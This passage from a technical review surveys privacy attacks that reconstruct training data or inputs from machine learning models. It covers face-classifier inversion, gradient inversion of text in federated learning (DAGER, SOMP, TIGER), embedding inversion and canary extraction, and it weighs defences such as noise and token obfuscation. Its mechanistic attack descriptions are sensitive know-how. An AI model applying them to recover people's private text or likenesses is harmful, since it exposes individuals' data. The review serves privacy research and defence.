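The two papers also seem to disagree about longer training. Haim and colleagues found that it improved reconstructions, whereas Refael and colleagues argue that it makes them less reliable. Both could be right, because the attacker knew the pixel range only in the first case.

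### Typical faces and individual photographs

Wen and colleagues tested ten attacks on image models, and none reproduced the training data exactly. They trained face classifiers on six sets of 1,000 to 20,000 CelebA photographs. To measure memorisation, they compared how often a model classified a photograph correctly with and without that photograph in its training set. The average difference fell from 1.000 for the smallest training set to 0.301 for the largest.

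They then chose 1,000 photographs that appeared in all six training sets. For each photograph, they showed OpenAI's GPT-4o the closest reconstruction from each model and asked which one looked most like the original. With the attack from *The Secret Revealer*, GPT-4o chose the reconstruction from the model trained on 1,000 photographs 33.5% of the time, and the one from the model trained on 20,000 photographs 5.3% of the time. Random choice would give 16.7% for each. The rate did not always fall as the training set grew. With PLG-MI, GPT-4o chose reconstructions from the model trained on 10,000 photographs more often than those from the model trained on 2,000. A smaller test on text embeddings also showed worse recovery with larger training sets.

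Wen and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of training photographs that were the closest match to at least one reconstruction. For the attack from *The Secret Revealer*, coverage fell from 100% to 38.33% as the training set grew. But the reconstructions became more similar to the training photographs by a standard measure that compares whole collections of images. This means the attack was producing more plausible faces even as it got worse at capturing individual photographs.

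Lower memorisation may not be the only reason. The smallest training set seems to have contained about one photograph per person, since Wen and colleagues refer to 1,000 identities. A typical image of a person will resemble the only training photograph of them, but if the model has learned from 20 photographs of the same person, one reconstruction can't closely match them all. Wen and colleagues similarly explain that attacks with GANs reconstruct data at the level of the class. An experiment that varied memorisation while keeping the number of photographs per person fixed would separate the two causes.

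Most attacks on image models are designed to recover a typical member of a class. In the table of 19 attacks by Zhou and colleagues, 17 recover a representative image, a range of class images or a person's identity. The other two reconstruct an input from the model's output for it. The table does not describe any of the 19 attacks as recovering a copy of a training example.

This distinction affects which defences work. *The Secret Revealer* reports that differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change a model, did little to stop its attack. This is probably because a person's recognisable features appear in all their photographs, so the model can learn them without depending much on any single one. Differential privacy is better suited to protecting individual records, which the privacy bounds by Balle and co-authors also cover.

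The many published attacks on face recognisers therefore provide little evidence about whether classifiers leak individual training records. The difference between how much is known about this leakage in image models and in text models is smaller than the number of papers suggests.

### What image attacks still reveal

Some attacks reveal what particular people look like. In the best setup, Gemini accepted 79.93% of LOMMA's reconstructions as matching the target. Gemini's error rates are too low to explain this result. It incorrectly matched photographs of different people 8.25% of the time in a separate test with real CelebA photographs, and its error rate on reconstructions was 22.88%. The generator had trained only on images of other people, so the information about the targets must have come from the model under attack.

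The choice of generator still had a large effect. LOMMA's success rate fell to 55.27% when Ho and colleagues used a generator trained on FFHQ. The attack works best when the generator's training images resemble the private ones.

An attacker may not need access to the model's parameters either. In another test by Ho and colleagues, an attack that used only predicted labels had a success rate of 72.91%, according to Gemini.

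A likeness can be harmful even if it doesn't copy any photograph. For example, someone who obtained the face recogniser for an office entry system could use it to learn what a named employee looks like, even if the employee had never put a photograph online. The same attack on a chest X-ray model whose classes are diagnoses would not identify a patient.

Attacks can also expose details unrelated to the classes. Wen and colleagues trained a face classifier on data that included images with a black square in one corner. The DeepInversion attack reproduced the square without outside images, so the information must have come from the classifier.

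## Does the discreteness of text protect it?

Discreteness does not reliably protect text from an attacker who sees a detailed signal that a model computed from it, such as a gradient or an embedding. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2019, and attackers can now recover whole sentences word for word from both kinds of signal.

The number of possible texts is not the main difficulty in reconstructing text. Attackers reconstruct images, and there are far more possible images than short texts. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 possible levels for each pixel value, can take $256^{150{,}528}$, or about $10^{362{,}500}$, forms, while GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens.

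An attacker needs feedback on guesses that are only partly right. In attacks on images, the gradient provides this feedback for each pixel. Early attacks on text had no reliable equivalent for individual tokens, but later attacks found one.

### Matching gradients

Gradient inversion began with a 2019 method called Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG), which adjusts a dummy example until its gradient matches the one a client sent. Its inventors tried it on both images and text. DLG recovered part of the text used to train BERT, a Google language model for analysing text, according to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024). To reconstruct text, attacks of this kind adjust the token vectors, then replace each one with the nearest real token.

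In *TAG*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed how the attack measures the mismatch between the two gradients. They recovered up to 88.9% of the tokens in CoLA, a collection of short sentences for testing judgments of grammar, and reported a recovery rate 1.5 times that of earlier methods. The attack worked better on short inputs and small vocabularies.

An attacker who recovers the right tokens must still find their order to reconstruct the sentence, since "the doctor sued the patient" and "the patient sued the doctor" contain the same words. In BERT, the part of each input vector that encodes the token outweighs the part that encodes its position, so gradient matching finds tokens more easily than their order.

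*LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) therefore alternated between two searches. It adjusted the vectors by gradient descent, then rearranged the resulting tokens, using GPT-2's perplexity to help choose the best order. GPT-2 served as a prior, much as image generators do in attacks on face recognisers.

These attacks relied on convenient conditions. Many training programs use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step and so adds noise to the gradient. Feng and colleagues point out that earlier researchers tested their attacks with dropout disabled, and that LAMP required the exact length of each sentence. Their own attack, GRAB, estimates the text and the switched-off neurons together. It also treats the padding after a short sentence as one more token to recover, so it doesn't require the lengths in advance.

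GRAB also works when clients freeze the embedding table, the part of the model that stores a vector for each token. Defenders freeze it because, in many models, the only non-zero rows in its gradient belong to tokens in the client's text, which directly reveals the client's vocabulary. Against BERT-type models, GRAB recovered up to 92.9% of the data in standard tests. With dropout on and the table frozen, its recovery rate was up to 48.5% higher than the best earlier attack's.

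### Checking one token at a time

*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) replaced gradient matching with a test that lets an attacker accept or reject a single token without knowing the rest of the sentence.

The test uses the first attention layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models. The layer multiplies each token's vector by a matrix of parameters, $W$. Let $Z$ be a matrix whose rows are the vectors of all $b$ tokens in a client's batch, so that the layer computes $Q = ZW$. The gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is then

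$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}$$

Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of $Z$, which are the token vectors. If each vector has $d$ numbers and the batch has fewer than $d$ tokens, the columns span only part of the $d$-dimensional space. Under a mild condition that usually holds in practice, this part contains the vector of every token in the batch, but a random vector has zero probability of lying in it.

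For example, suppose each vector had only three numbers and the batch contained two tokens. Every column of the gradient would lie in the plane that contains both token vectors. An attacker who saw the gradient could find this plane without knowing the tokens, then search the vocabulary and keep only the tokens whose vectors lie in it. Computers round their results, so DAGER accepts a vector if its distance from the relevant part of the space is below a small threshold.

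In models such as GPT-2, the vector that enters the first layer depends on both the token and its position. The attacker therefore tests every token at every position. For 20 positions, this takes 1,005,140 tests, which is feasible, unlike trying all of the about $10^{94}$ possible sequences.

The attack then uses the second attention layer to assemble sentences. GPT-2 is a decoder, so the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The attacker takes a correct opening, adds each candidate token for the next position, computes the resulting vector and tests it against the second layer's gradient. If the batch has 16 sentences and the first stage let through no wrong tokens, there are at most 16 openings and 16 candidates at each position, or 256 combinations. BERT is an encoder, in which the vector at each position depends on the whole sentence, so the attack has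 to test complete sentences and uses shortcuts to limit their number.

Discreteness helps this attack because each position can hold only one of 50,257 tokens, so the attacker can check them all. The result is either exactly right or wrong. A pixel-matching attack has no comparable way to turn a close match into an exact copy.

Petrov and colleagues recovered batches of up to 128 sentences almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, which measure how many words and pairs of neighbouring words two texts share. Their attack was 20 times faster than earlier ones at the same batch size and could handle batches ten times larger.

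These attacks mainly targeted models that clients were training to sort text into two classes, such as sentiment classifiers. The classes reveal nothing about individuals, but the attacks still recovered complete sentences from the training updates. Uninformative classes therefore don't protect text during federated learning, although an attacker who has only the finished classifier never sees these updates.

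Exact recovery of whole batches became possible for images and text in the same year, 2024. DAGER, the text attack, extends SPEAR, which four of the same researchers had published earlier that year. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) describes SPEAR as recovering large batches of images exactly. SPEAR relies on features of simpler networks that standard transformers lack, so DAGER exploits the gradients differently.

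### When a batch contains too many tokens

DAGER's test fails when the batch has about as many tokens as each vector has numbers. In the three-dimensional example, a third token's vector would usually point out of the plane. The three vectors would then cover the whole space, so every token in the vocabulary would pass the test.

The smallest GPT-2 model has vectors of 768 numbers, so 48 sentences of 16 tokens fill the space. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has vectors of 4,096 numbers, so filling the space takes 256 such sentences. This attack therefore recovers more text from larger models.

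Li and Li designed their attack, SOMP, for gradients that mix many long texts. It selects likely tokens from the gradient, uses a language model to help assemble them into candidate sentences, and computes the gradient each candidate would have produced. It then looks for a small set of candidates whose gradients add up to the observed one.

The table shows their ROUGE-L scores for GPT-J with 16 texts in each batch. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and a perfect reconstruction scores 100.

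| Texts | LAMP | GRAB | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: short example sentences | 1.4 | 24.3 | 84.8 | 89.7 |
| SST-2: short extracts from film reviews | 1.8 | 22.3 | 87.1 | 92.6 |
| IMDB: film reviews of up to 512 tokens | 0.1 | 0.9 | 31.6 | 76.4 |

SOMP did only slightly better than DAGER on short texts but much better on long ones, and it still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews. The attack also needs little computing power. Against GPT-2, it took between 11 and 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card for a batch of 16 reviews.

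The table is better evidence of how well SOMP works than of how poorly the older attacks do. Li and Li ran their own versions of those attacks, and DAGER's score of 84.8 on CoLA is well below the near-perfect scores in its original paper, which used different models. The limit on batch size can't explain the difference, because sixteen short sentences contain far fewer than 4,096 tokens. GRAB was built for encoders, but Li and Li ran it on GPT-J, which is a decoder.

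All these attacks assume that the attacker runs the server or can intercept what a client sends to it. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, showed that an ordinary participant can recover other clients' text too. Every client receives the shared model before and after each round of training. In the simplest form of federated learning, the change in the model divided by the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, gives the average gradient $G$. If $c$ clients took part, the attacker can remove their own gradient and obtain the average of the others:

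$$R = \frac{cG - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

The attacker works out which tokens appear in the other clients' text and builds candidate sentences from them. If a candidate was in the training data, its gradient must be present in $R$ at a consistent strength. The attack estimates this strength separately from several tokens in the candidate and accepts the candidate only if the estimates agree. It then subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences from $R$, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find, and repeats the process.

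In one test, the gradient combined 128 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens from four clients, a total of 2,048 tokens, in a model whose vectors had only 768 dimensions. The first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly, and seven more passes brought the total to 100, with no false ones. In the best result with more tokens than dimensions, the attack recovered 80.2% of the sentences. It also recovered phone numbers and a street address from the emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company.

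The attack avoids DAGER's limit by using a wider layer of the network, where the number of distinct tokens matters more than the total. The 2,048 tokens in the film-review test included only 921 distinct tokens, well below that layer's width of 3,072.

Recovery still falls towards zero as the gradient combines more text. Longer sentences also cause errors. In Shrikanth and colleagues' test on emails, 80% of the accepted sentences were correct with a cap of 64 tokens, and 66.7% with a cap of 96. The full attack also requires a particular arrangement of layers, which GPT-J has but GPT-2 lacks. Across several tests, a reduced version for GPT-2 accepted 57 sentences, 38 of which were exact.

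### Obstacles in real federated learning

Clients often take several training steps before they send an update. When Zhu and colleagues tested nine attacks on images, many reconstructed the images well from the gradient of a single example but poorly once clients had taken several steps on batches. The most successful attack required the server to insert extra layers into the model, which made training noticeably worse.

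After several steps, the update is a sum of gradients that the client computed with different parameters, most of which the server never saw. An attack that tries to reproduce the update must account for these intermediate versions of the model. A test for individual tokens should be less affected, because each step still adds a weighted sum of token vectors to the first attention layer's update, and fine-tuning changes those vectors only slightly. The total should therefore stay close to the space spanned by the client's token vectors.

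The experiments on text support this reasoning. Li and Li still recovered substantial text after several local steps. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered the same number of sentences with all 20 combinations of step count and learning rate they tried. None of the nine attacks Zhu and colleagues tested was designed for text, so their pessimistic conclusion doesn't extend to text. Under these conditions, text might be easier to attack than images, though a fair comparison would need the same model design and training schedule for both.

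Another obstacle is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. It hides individual gradients from the attacker, and the sum may contain too many tokens for DAGER to separate. However, it should not stop the kind of attack by another client that Shrikanth and colleagues describe, because that attack uses only the average.

Noise is more effective, at least against attacks that depend on exact calculations. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered no sentences at any noise level they tested. Their attack also failed when the server used FedAdam, an update rule that rescales the change to each parameter separately, though they caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still work. Clipping, which limits the size of a gradient, made no difference to the attack.

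But *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that tolerates some noise. It gradually adjusts vectors to bring them closer to the part of the space that the gradient reveals, rather than accepting or rejecting tokens at once, so a small error doesn't immediately eliminate the right token. This combines DAGER's discovery with the continuous search of the earlier attacks.

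With the kind of noise used in differential privacy, TIGER's ROUGE-1 score on a decoder stayed above 70% up to a noise level of 0.001, while DAGER recovered almost nothing. On an encoder, TIGER reached 60% with batches of up to 16 texts. Noise that stops one attack may therefore not stop another. These results don't show that strong differential privacy fails, because the privacy guarantee depends on clipping and the number of training steps as well as the noise level.

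A different defence changes the text before training. In *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) replace each token with one that has a similar vector but a different meaning. Their method, GHOST, excludes near-synonyms and other forms of the same word, then picks the substitutes that best preserve the vectors inside the model. The strongest attacks recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens. Classifiers trained on the altered text performed comparably to those trained on the original, scoring up to 0.92 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

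Most of this protection comes from the substitution. For encoders such as BERT, the altered text scored only 0.01 to 0.04 on ROUGE-1 against the original, so even an attack that recovered the altered text perfectly would seem to have failed. The protection therefore depends on whether an attacker can work back from the substitutes to the original words. GHOST withstood attackers who knew its method and settings, but a better attack might exploit the requirement that the altered text produce nearly the same internal vectors as the original.

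### Recovering text from embeddings

A single embedding gives an attacker less to work with than a gradient, but it has plenty of room for the details of a short text. Specifying 32 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary takes about 500 bits, while an embedding of 768 numbers stored at 16 bits each occupies 12,288 bits. Even so, companies that store embeddings sometimes believe that nobody can turn them back into text.

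*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) introduced Vec2Text, an attack that guesses the text behind an embedding, embeds the guess and corrects it. The attacker needs to know which embedding model produced the vector and be able to query that model, but doesn't need its parameters or gradients.

One trained model turns the target embedding $e$ into a first guess, $x^{(0)}$. The attacker sends this guess to the embedding model $\phi$ and receives its embedding, $\hat{e}^{(0)} = \phi(x^{(0)})$. A second trained model, the corrector $C$, then revises the guess. At each step $t$, it computes

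$$x^{(t+1)} = C\big(e,\; \hat{e}^{(t)},\; e-\hat{e}^{(t)},\; x^{(t)}\big)$$

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that the corrector receives the target embedding, the guess and its embedding, and the difference between the two embeddings. It learns from many examples how to reword the guess to reduce that difference. The attacker can also keep several candidate texts at each step and continue with those whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding.

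Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its strongest reported setting. Morris and colleagues also used it to recover personal information from clinical notes.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted the attack to newer commercial models from OpenAI and Mistral. For comparison, they included GTR-base, an open model from the original experiments. They trained the attack on about 8.8 million short web passages, then tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with 800 in each category. The table shows how often the attack recovered the whole text, ignoring capitalisation and spacing.

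| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |

These rates are far below 92%, even for GTR-base. Elaasar and Lopes used different texts, allowed at most five corrections and followed only one candidate at a time, so their results probably understate what a more persistent attacker could recover. They also warn that another attack might rank the three models differently.

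The health-related texts were requests that contained words such as "symptom" or "hospital", not medical records. Many may have followed common patterns, such as "What are the symptoms of...", which would make them easier to guess. The inexact reconstructions were usually close in meaning to the originals, but Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers. A reconstruction with the wrong name can still be close in meaning, but it reveals much less about a particular person.

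Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five workstation graphics cards. The attacker has to train it only once for each embedding model and can then invert any number of stolen vectors. Adding noise to the stored embeddings is one possible defence, but it can make search results less accurate.

### Recovering prompts from activations and probabilities

In collaborative inference, a dishonest participant sees activations that are much more detailed than a single embedding, because they include a vector for every token in the prompt. The obstacle Qu and colleagues identified is that many meaningless inputs produce similar activations, and methods for inverting embeddings often returned one of these inputs.

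Their attack overcomes this in two stages. It first searches for input vectors that would produce the observed activations, with a penalty that keeps them close to the vectors of real tokens. It then uses the result to narrow the choice of actual tokens, and checks candidates against the activations. A language model helps make the text readable. As in DAGER, the attacker benefits because they can check specific tokens against the signal.

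The attack reached its 88.4% token accuracy on Llama-65B with the attacker in the hardest position, last of four participants. Accuracy was still 85.4% on a related model when the attacker didn't know all the user's adjustments to it. Adding substantial noise to the activations reduced accuracy only to 79.5%. Depth and discreteness together did not protect the prompts, although the attacker needed most of the model's parameters.

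An attacker with less access may still see the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token. These depend on the whole prompt, including any hidden instructions. In 2024, Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct prompts from such probabilities, including those of Llama 2. Qu and colleagues report that this method did poorly in their setting. They suspect that a trained decoder's output drifts from the signal over a long text because the decoder doesn't check it against the signal along the way. Vec2Text partly avoids this problem by embedding each new guess.

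### Training data and other inputs

Of these attacks, only gradient inversion is designed to recover training data. Vec2Text and the attacks on activations and next-token probabilities recover text that someone has submitted to a model, so they provide little evidence of what a trained model retains.

Discreteness slowed the early attacks, but it did not prevent exact recovery once attackers could check tokens or whole guesses against a detailed signal. Exact recovery of training data, however, depends on access to updates during training, so the attacks are only limited evidence against the argument that text is hard to reconstruct.

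## What can be recovered from a finished text classifier

Attackers who have only a finished text classifier have mostly recovered single words or short strings of digits missing from sentences they otherwise knew. Nobody appears to have recovered a whole private text from an ordinary classifier. Some evidence suggests that classifiers retain private details they don't need for classification, but the best of it comes from models that read receipts and forms.

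Most of the attacked models are fine-tuned versions of BERT. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, and that dataset is often private.

### Filling in a missing secret

In *Canary Extraction in Natural Language Understanding Models*, Parikh, Dupuy and Gupta (2022) attacked models that interpret users' commands. They added a canary, such as "my pin code is" followed by four random digits, to the training data and then tried to recover the digits. The attacker had white-box access and knew the opening words, the correct labels and the number of missing digits.

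They first adjusted the vectors of the missing tokens by gradient descent and replaced each with the nearest real token. This did about as well as random guessing, as the argument from discreteness would predict. They then restricted the search to blends of real tokens. For each missing position, the attack keeps one adjustable score $z_v$ for every candidate token $v$ and feeds the model the vector

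$$e = \sum_{v} a_v w_v, \qquad a_v = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $w_v$ is the model's vector for token $v$, and the weights $a_v$ add up to 1. Gradient descent changes the scores to lower the model's loss on the correct labels. Meanwhile the temperature $T$ falls, which pushes the blend towards a single token. At the end, the attacker picks the token with the largest weight.

The attack worked best with 1,000 copies of the canary, recovering the full PIN in five of ten trials. With a single copy it succeeded in one of ten trials, compared with one in 10,000 for a random guess. But the attack chose among only ten digits, or 12 colour names in another test, whereas a normal vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

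The labels also helped the attack. Parikh and colleagues seem to have created special labels for the canaries, such as "PinIntent". If so, every training example in that class was a copy of the same sentence, and a representative example of the class would be the secret itself. A face recogniser trained on one photograph per person has the same weakness.

The attack's accuracy fell to almost zero when Parikh and colleagues used dropout or stopped training once the model no longer improved on held-out data, both of which are common practices. They were unsure why the attack worked, since it did better on one dataset than on a smaller one that should have been easier to memorise.

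Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022), in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, tested an attack that needs only black-box access to the model. They fine-tuned BERT to assign 10,000 Reddit posts to 100 forums, after adding a canary of ten random words to the forum with the fewest posts. The attacker knew the start of the canary, tried every word in the vocabulary as the next one, and ranked the words by the probability the model then gave to the correct forum.

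At first this revealed little, because seven to nine words of the canary were enough for the model to predict the forum with high confidence, and the last word hardly changed the probability. Elmahdy and colleagues therefore added decoys to the other forums. These had the same opening as the canary but different endings, so the model had to use the ending to tell the forums apart.

The attack was allowed 100 guesses, and the training data contained 100 copies of the canary and a decoy in every other forum. It found the canary's last word in 80% to 90% of runs and the last two words in 20% to 30%, but never the last three. Without decoys, it found the last word in only 10% of runs, compared with 0.6% for random guessing. Most private details don't affect the choice of class, so a classifier's output doesn't reveal them.

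*Deconstructing Classifiers* (Elmahdy and Salem, 2023) narrows the search by using what BERT learned about language when it was first trained to predict hidden words. Fine-tuning replaces the final layer, which made those predictions, with one that chooses a class. An attacker with white-box access puts the original layer back and uses the model to generate words that could fill the gap. The attacker then restores the classifying layer, tries each word in the sentence and ranks the words by the classifier's loss.

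The table shows the average position of the correct word in the final ranking, where lower is better. The hidden word is the last in each sentence. The vocabulary had 22,413 words, so a random ranking would place the correct one at about 11,200 on average.

| Canary | Yelp, 5 copies | Yelp, 100 copies | Reddit, 5 copies | Reddit, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King James is the best | 13 | 4 | 19 | 24 |
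| My social security number is 1968 | 1,474 | 16 | 556 | 28 |
| My social security number is 1974 | 547 | 158 | 847 | 48 |
| Annabelle buys paranormal UFO towels | 1,098 | 3,150 | 1,520 | 238 |
| Johnstone doctrines raiding dispatch internship | 1,311 | 4,697 | 3,353 | 2,724 |

An attacker could test 16 candidates for a number, but a list with the right word in 3,000th place is nearly useless. Adding more copies of the canary even made some rankings worse. A good rank doesn't prove memorisation, because some words are easy to guess. Ordinary BERT, which had never seen the canaries, ranked "move" about tenth for "Love makes the chest move". Elmahdy and Salem compared their method with an exhaustive search and with candidates from ordinary BERT, but not with a classifier trained without the canaries. That comparison would have shown how much the canaries contributed.

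Each canary had only one unknown word, and Elmahdy and Salem call the number of unknown words the main limit of their method. If the attacker keeps 1,000 candidates for each position, three unknown words give a billion combinations, and the attacker can learn little from the classifier about whether one word is right while the others are still wrong.

### Generating whole texts

Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar (2022), in *Text Revealer*, tried to reconstruct whole texts without knowing any part of a private record. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on public texts similar to the private ones and collected common phrases from those texts to use as openings. As GPT-2 continues an opening, the attack adjusts GPT-2's internal vectors to raise the probability that the target classifier assigns to a chosen class. The method is similar to using an image generator to attack a face recogniser, and it also needs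 white-box access.

They tested the attack on short messages labelled with one of six emotions and on Yelp reviews labelled with one to five stars. They randomly assigned 80% of each dataset to the public set and 20% to the private set. The table gives the results against BERT. "Words recovered" is the share of words in the private texts that the attack produced, excluding common words such as "the". "Right class" is how often a second classifier assigned the output to the intended class.

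| Method | Emotion: words recovered | Emotion: right class | Yelp: words recovered | Yelp: right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting token vectors directly | 34.3% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-2 without the classifier | 59.4% | 73.7% | 73.2% | 22.2% |
| Text Revealer | 67.8% | 85.5% | 84.3% | 34.2% |

The classifier's feedback added only 8 to 11 percentage points to the share of words that GPT-2 recovered on its own. The share of words recovered is also a poor guide to privacy. On Yelp, the direct method produced meaningless strings of tokens, yet these matched more of the private words than GPT-2's fluent text did. Restaurant reviews share much of their vocabulary, so a large enough set of plausible words will match most of it.

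The examples that Zhang and colleagues print are loose paraphrases at best. For the private message "i feel blessed amazed and yes very excited", the reconstruction is "i feel blessed and grateful for the amazing new life". They chose which private message to compare by finding the longest match, so some resemblance was guaranteed. Another reconstruction correctly names a restaurant and its city, but the public set may well have contained other reviews of the same restaurant.

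In their survey, Yang and colleagues nonetheless describe Zhang and colleagues' attack as a faithful reconstruction of private training data. The results support only the weaker claim that feedback from the classifier makes generated text more typical of the chosen class. The steering technique was designed for this, to make GPT-2 write text with a desired attribute. A classifier trained on different reviews might have steered GPT-2 just as well, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

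### Language models as priors

A language model limits the search to plausible texts, and Text Revealer's output was far more fluent than the direct method's. But when the classes are emotions or star ratings, a plausible text doesn't identify a particular person.

A prior can also steer the attacker away from the details that matter most, because private details are often improbable. In one of Elmahdy and Salem's canaries, "May is the month Fusion", ordinary BERT ranked the last word 14,541st. An attacker who kept only BERT's top thousand suggestions would have discarded the right word before testing it on the classifier.

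But an attacker without a prior often gets nonsense. In *Reconstructing training data from document understanding models*, Dentan, Paran and Shabou (2024) attacked models that read scanned receipts and forms, and found that the token with the lowest loss was often absurd, such as "paranoia" in a date field. Many of these models are classifiers that label each token, for example as part of a company name, rather than the whole document.

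The attacker has white-box access to the target model, has a training document with one field blanked out, and knows how many tokens are missing. The attacker uses a public language model trained on similar documents to generate 128 candidates for the first missing token, puts each into the document, and computes the target model's loss. The attacker then picks a token using both the loss and the public model's probability, and repeats these steps for the next position.

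At best, the attack reconstructed 4.1% of the fields perfectly with one guess. The public model alone reconstructed 0.77% under the same conditions, so most of the correct answers depended on information from the target model. The fields recovered in various tests included names of people and companies that appeared only once in the training data. This is better evidence of leakage than the canary experiments provide, because the documents were real and contained no planted, repeated secrets. It is also direct evidence against the idea that uninformative classes protect private details, since a label such as "company" doesn't depend on which company is named.

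The attack used a public model as its prior, and that model's training data had to match the private data closely. The attack weakened when the training data included no receipts from 2018, the year about half the private receipts came from. When the public model was trained on tobacco industry forms instead of receipts, the attack did barely better than guessing. Image attacks also do worse with a mismatched generator, but they usually still reveal something.

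Researchers have hardly explored priors stronger than GPT-2 for attacks on text classifiers. No new reconstruction attacks on ordinary fine-tuned text classifiers appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026, and *Beyond Homophily* (2026) still uses Text Revealer as its example for classifiers when it reviews inversion attacks on text. Wen and colleagues used three text-classification datasets in their 2025 benchmark, but only to attack an embedding model and GPT-2. The poor results so far may therefore be due to weak tools as well as the difficulty of the problem.

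### Telling recovered text from invention

A language model used to reconstruct training text can produce a convincing name or phone number that appears nowhere in the training data. Unlike a researcher, an attacker can't check the reconstruction against the real records. Its fluency isn't evidence either, because the model produces fluent text whether or not the content came from the training data.

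An attacker can compare the target model with a reference model that was not trained on the private data. Any language model will assign a higher probability to 123456 than to 418463, but if only the target model assigns 418463 an unusually high probability, that number was probably in its training data. *Truth Serum* (2022) reports that, in tests on language models, comparison with just two reference models cut the number of guesses needed by a factor of 16.

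Dentan and colleagues applied the same idea to their document models. Their attacker made several guesses for each field, compared the target model's probabilities with the public model's, and kept the 40 fields with the most promising guesses, 5% of the total. In the best case, nine of the 40 were exactly right, against one for the public model alone. The tests that produced this result included models trained to fill in hidden words, which leak more than classifiers. For one realistic model that extracted information from receipts, six of the 40 were right, mixed in with 34 wrong ones.

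Specialists more often use membership inference to measure what classifiers memorise. In *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024) count a training example as memorised if a membership test finds it at least 55 times more likely to be in the training set than not. They explain that reconstruction attacks are harder to carry out on classifiers than on generative models, and often less successful. This supports the argument from difficulty, at least as a reason specialists choose other methods. Their test could help an attacker check a candidate text, but the attacker would first have to find the right candidate.

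### Finding a substitute for the training data

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, looked for public texts that could replace the private training texts. Their attacker knows the model's parameters before fine-tuning, $\theta_0$, and after, $\theta_f$. This assumption is realistic because many developers fine-tune a public model and then publish the result. The difference between the two versions reflects only the fine-tuning data. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019) had already shown that an attacker can learn much more from two versions of a language model than from one.

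The attacker collects public texts and labels them with the fine-tuned model. For each text $x$, they compute $u(x)$, the change that a training step on $x$ would make to the parameters, and score the text by

$$u(x)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

A high score means that training on the text would move the original model towards the fine-tuned one. Choosing the texts with the highest individual scores worked badly, probably because they were too similar to one another. The method, called SELECT, therefore adds texts one at a time and considers the combined effect of those already chosen. To save computation, it uses only the model's last layer.

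Morris and colleagues selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new classifier on them. The table shows the accuracy of this classifier, of one trained on randomly chosen passages, and of the original, which was trained on 10,000 real examples.

| Task | Random passages | SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News: four types of news | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia: 14 types of encyclopaedia entry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
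| IMDB: positive or negative film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

On AG News, the selected passages closed almost two thirds of the gap between random and real data, but they resembled the real articles only slightly more closely than random passages did. By one measure, their distance in meaning from the real articles was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages. In a separate test, replacing all the selected texts with real training examples reduced the distance to about 0.69.

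A substitute text can be useful for training without resembling the original, because a classifier only has to learn what separates the classes. A Wikipedia passage about a football club can teach it to recognise sports news as well as a private article about a match can. The passage contains nothing from that article, and SELECT can only return texts that are already in the public collection. If a hospital's notes have never been public, SELECT might find medical articles that train a similar classifier, but it could not find a patient's note.

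This still matters to a company that wants to keep its training data a trade secret, since a competitor could train a similar model without that data. The privacy risk grows if some of the private texts have leaked into the public collection. SELECT's choices came closer to the real data as the share of leaked texts rose, so an attacker might use SELECT to identify which public texts a model had trained on.

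### Reading training texts from the parameters

Haim and colleagues recovered individual training images by solving an equation that links a classifier's parameters to its training examples. Nobody appears to have applied their method to text, although *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) suggested it as future work.

Morris and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they write that such methods can't work on text because an attacker can't pass gradients back to discrete tokens. Parikh and colleagues passed gradients back to blends of token vectors instead, and gradient inversion attacks do something similar. Discreteness might even help the attacker. The equation has false solutions, but most would contain vectors that match no real token, so the attacker could reject them, much as an attacker on images can reject impossible pixel values.

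The type of model is a more serious obstacle. *ImpMIA* (2025) points out that attacks based on this equation have worked only on simple networks with at most a few thousand training examples. Most text classifiers are transformers, which are much more complex.

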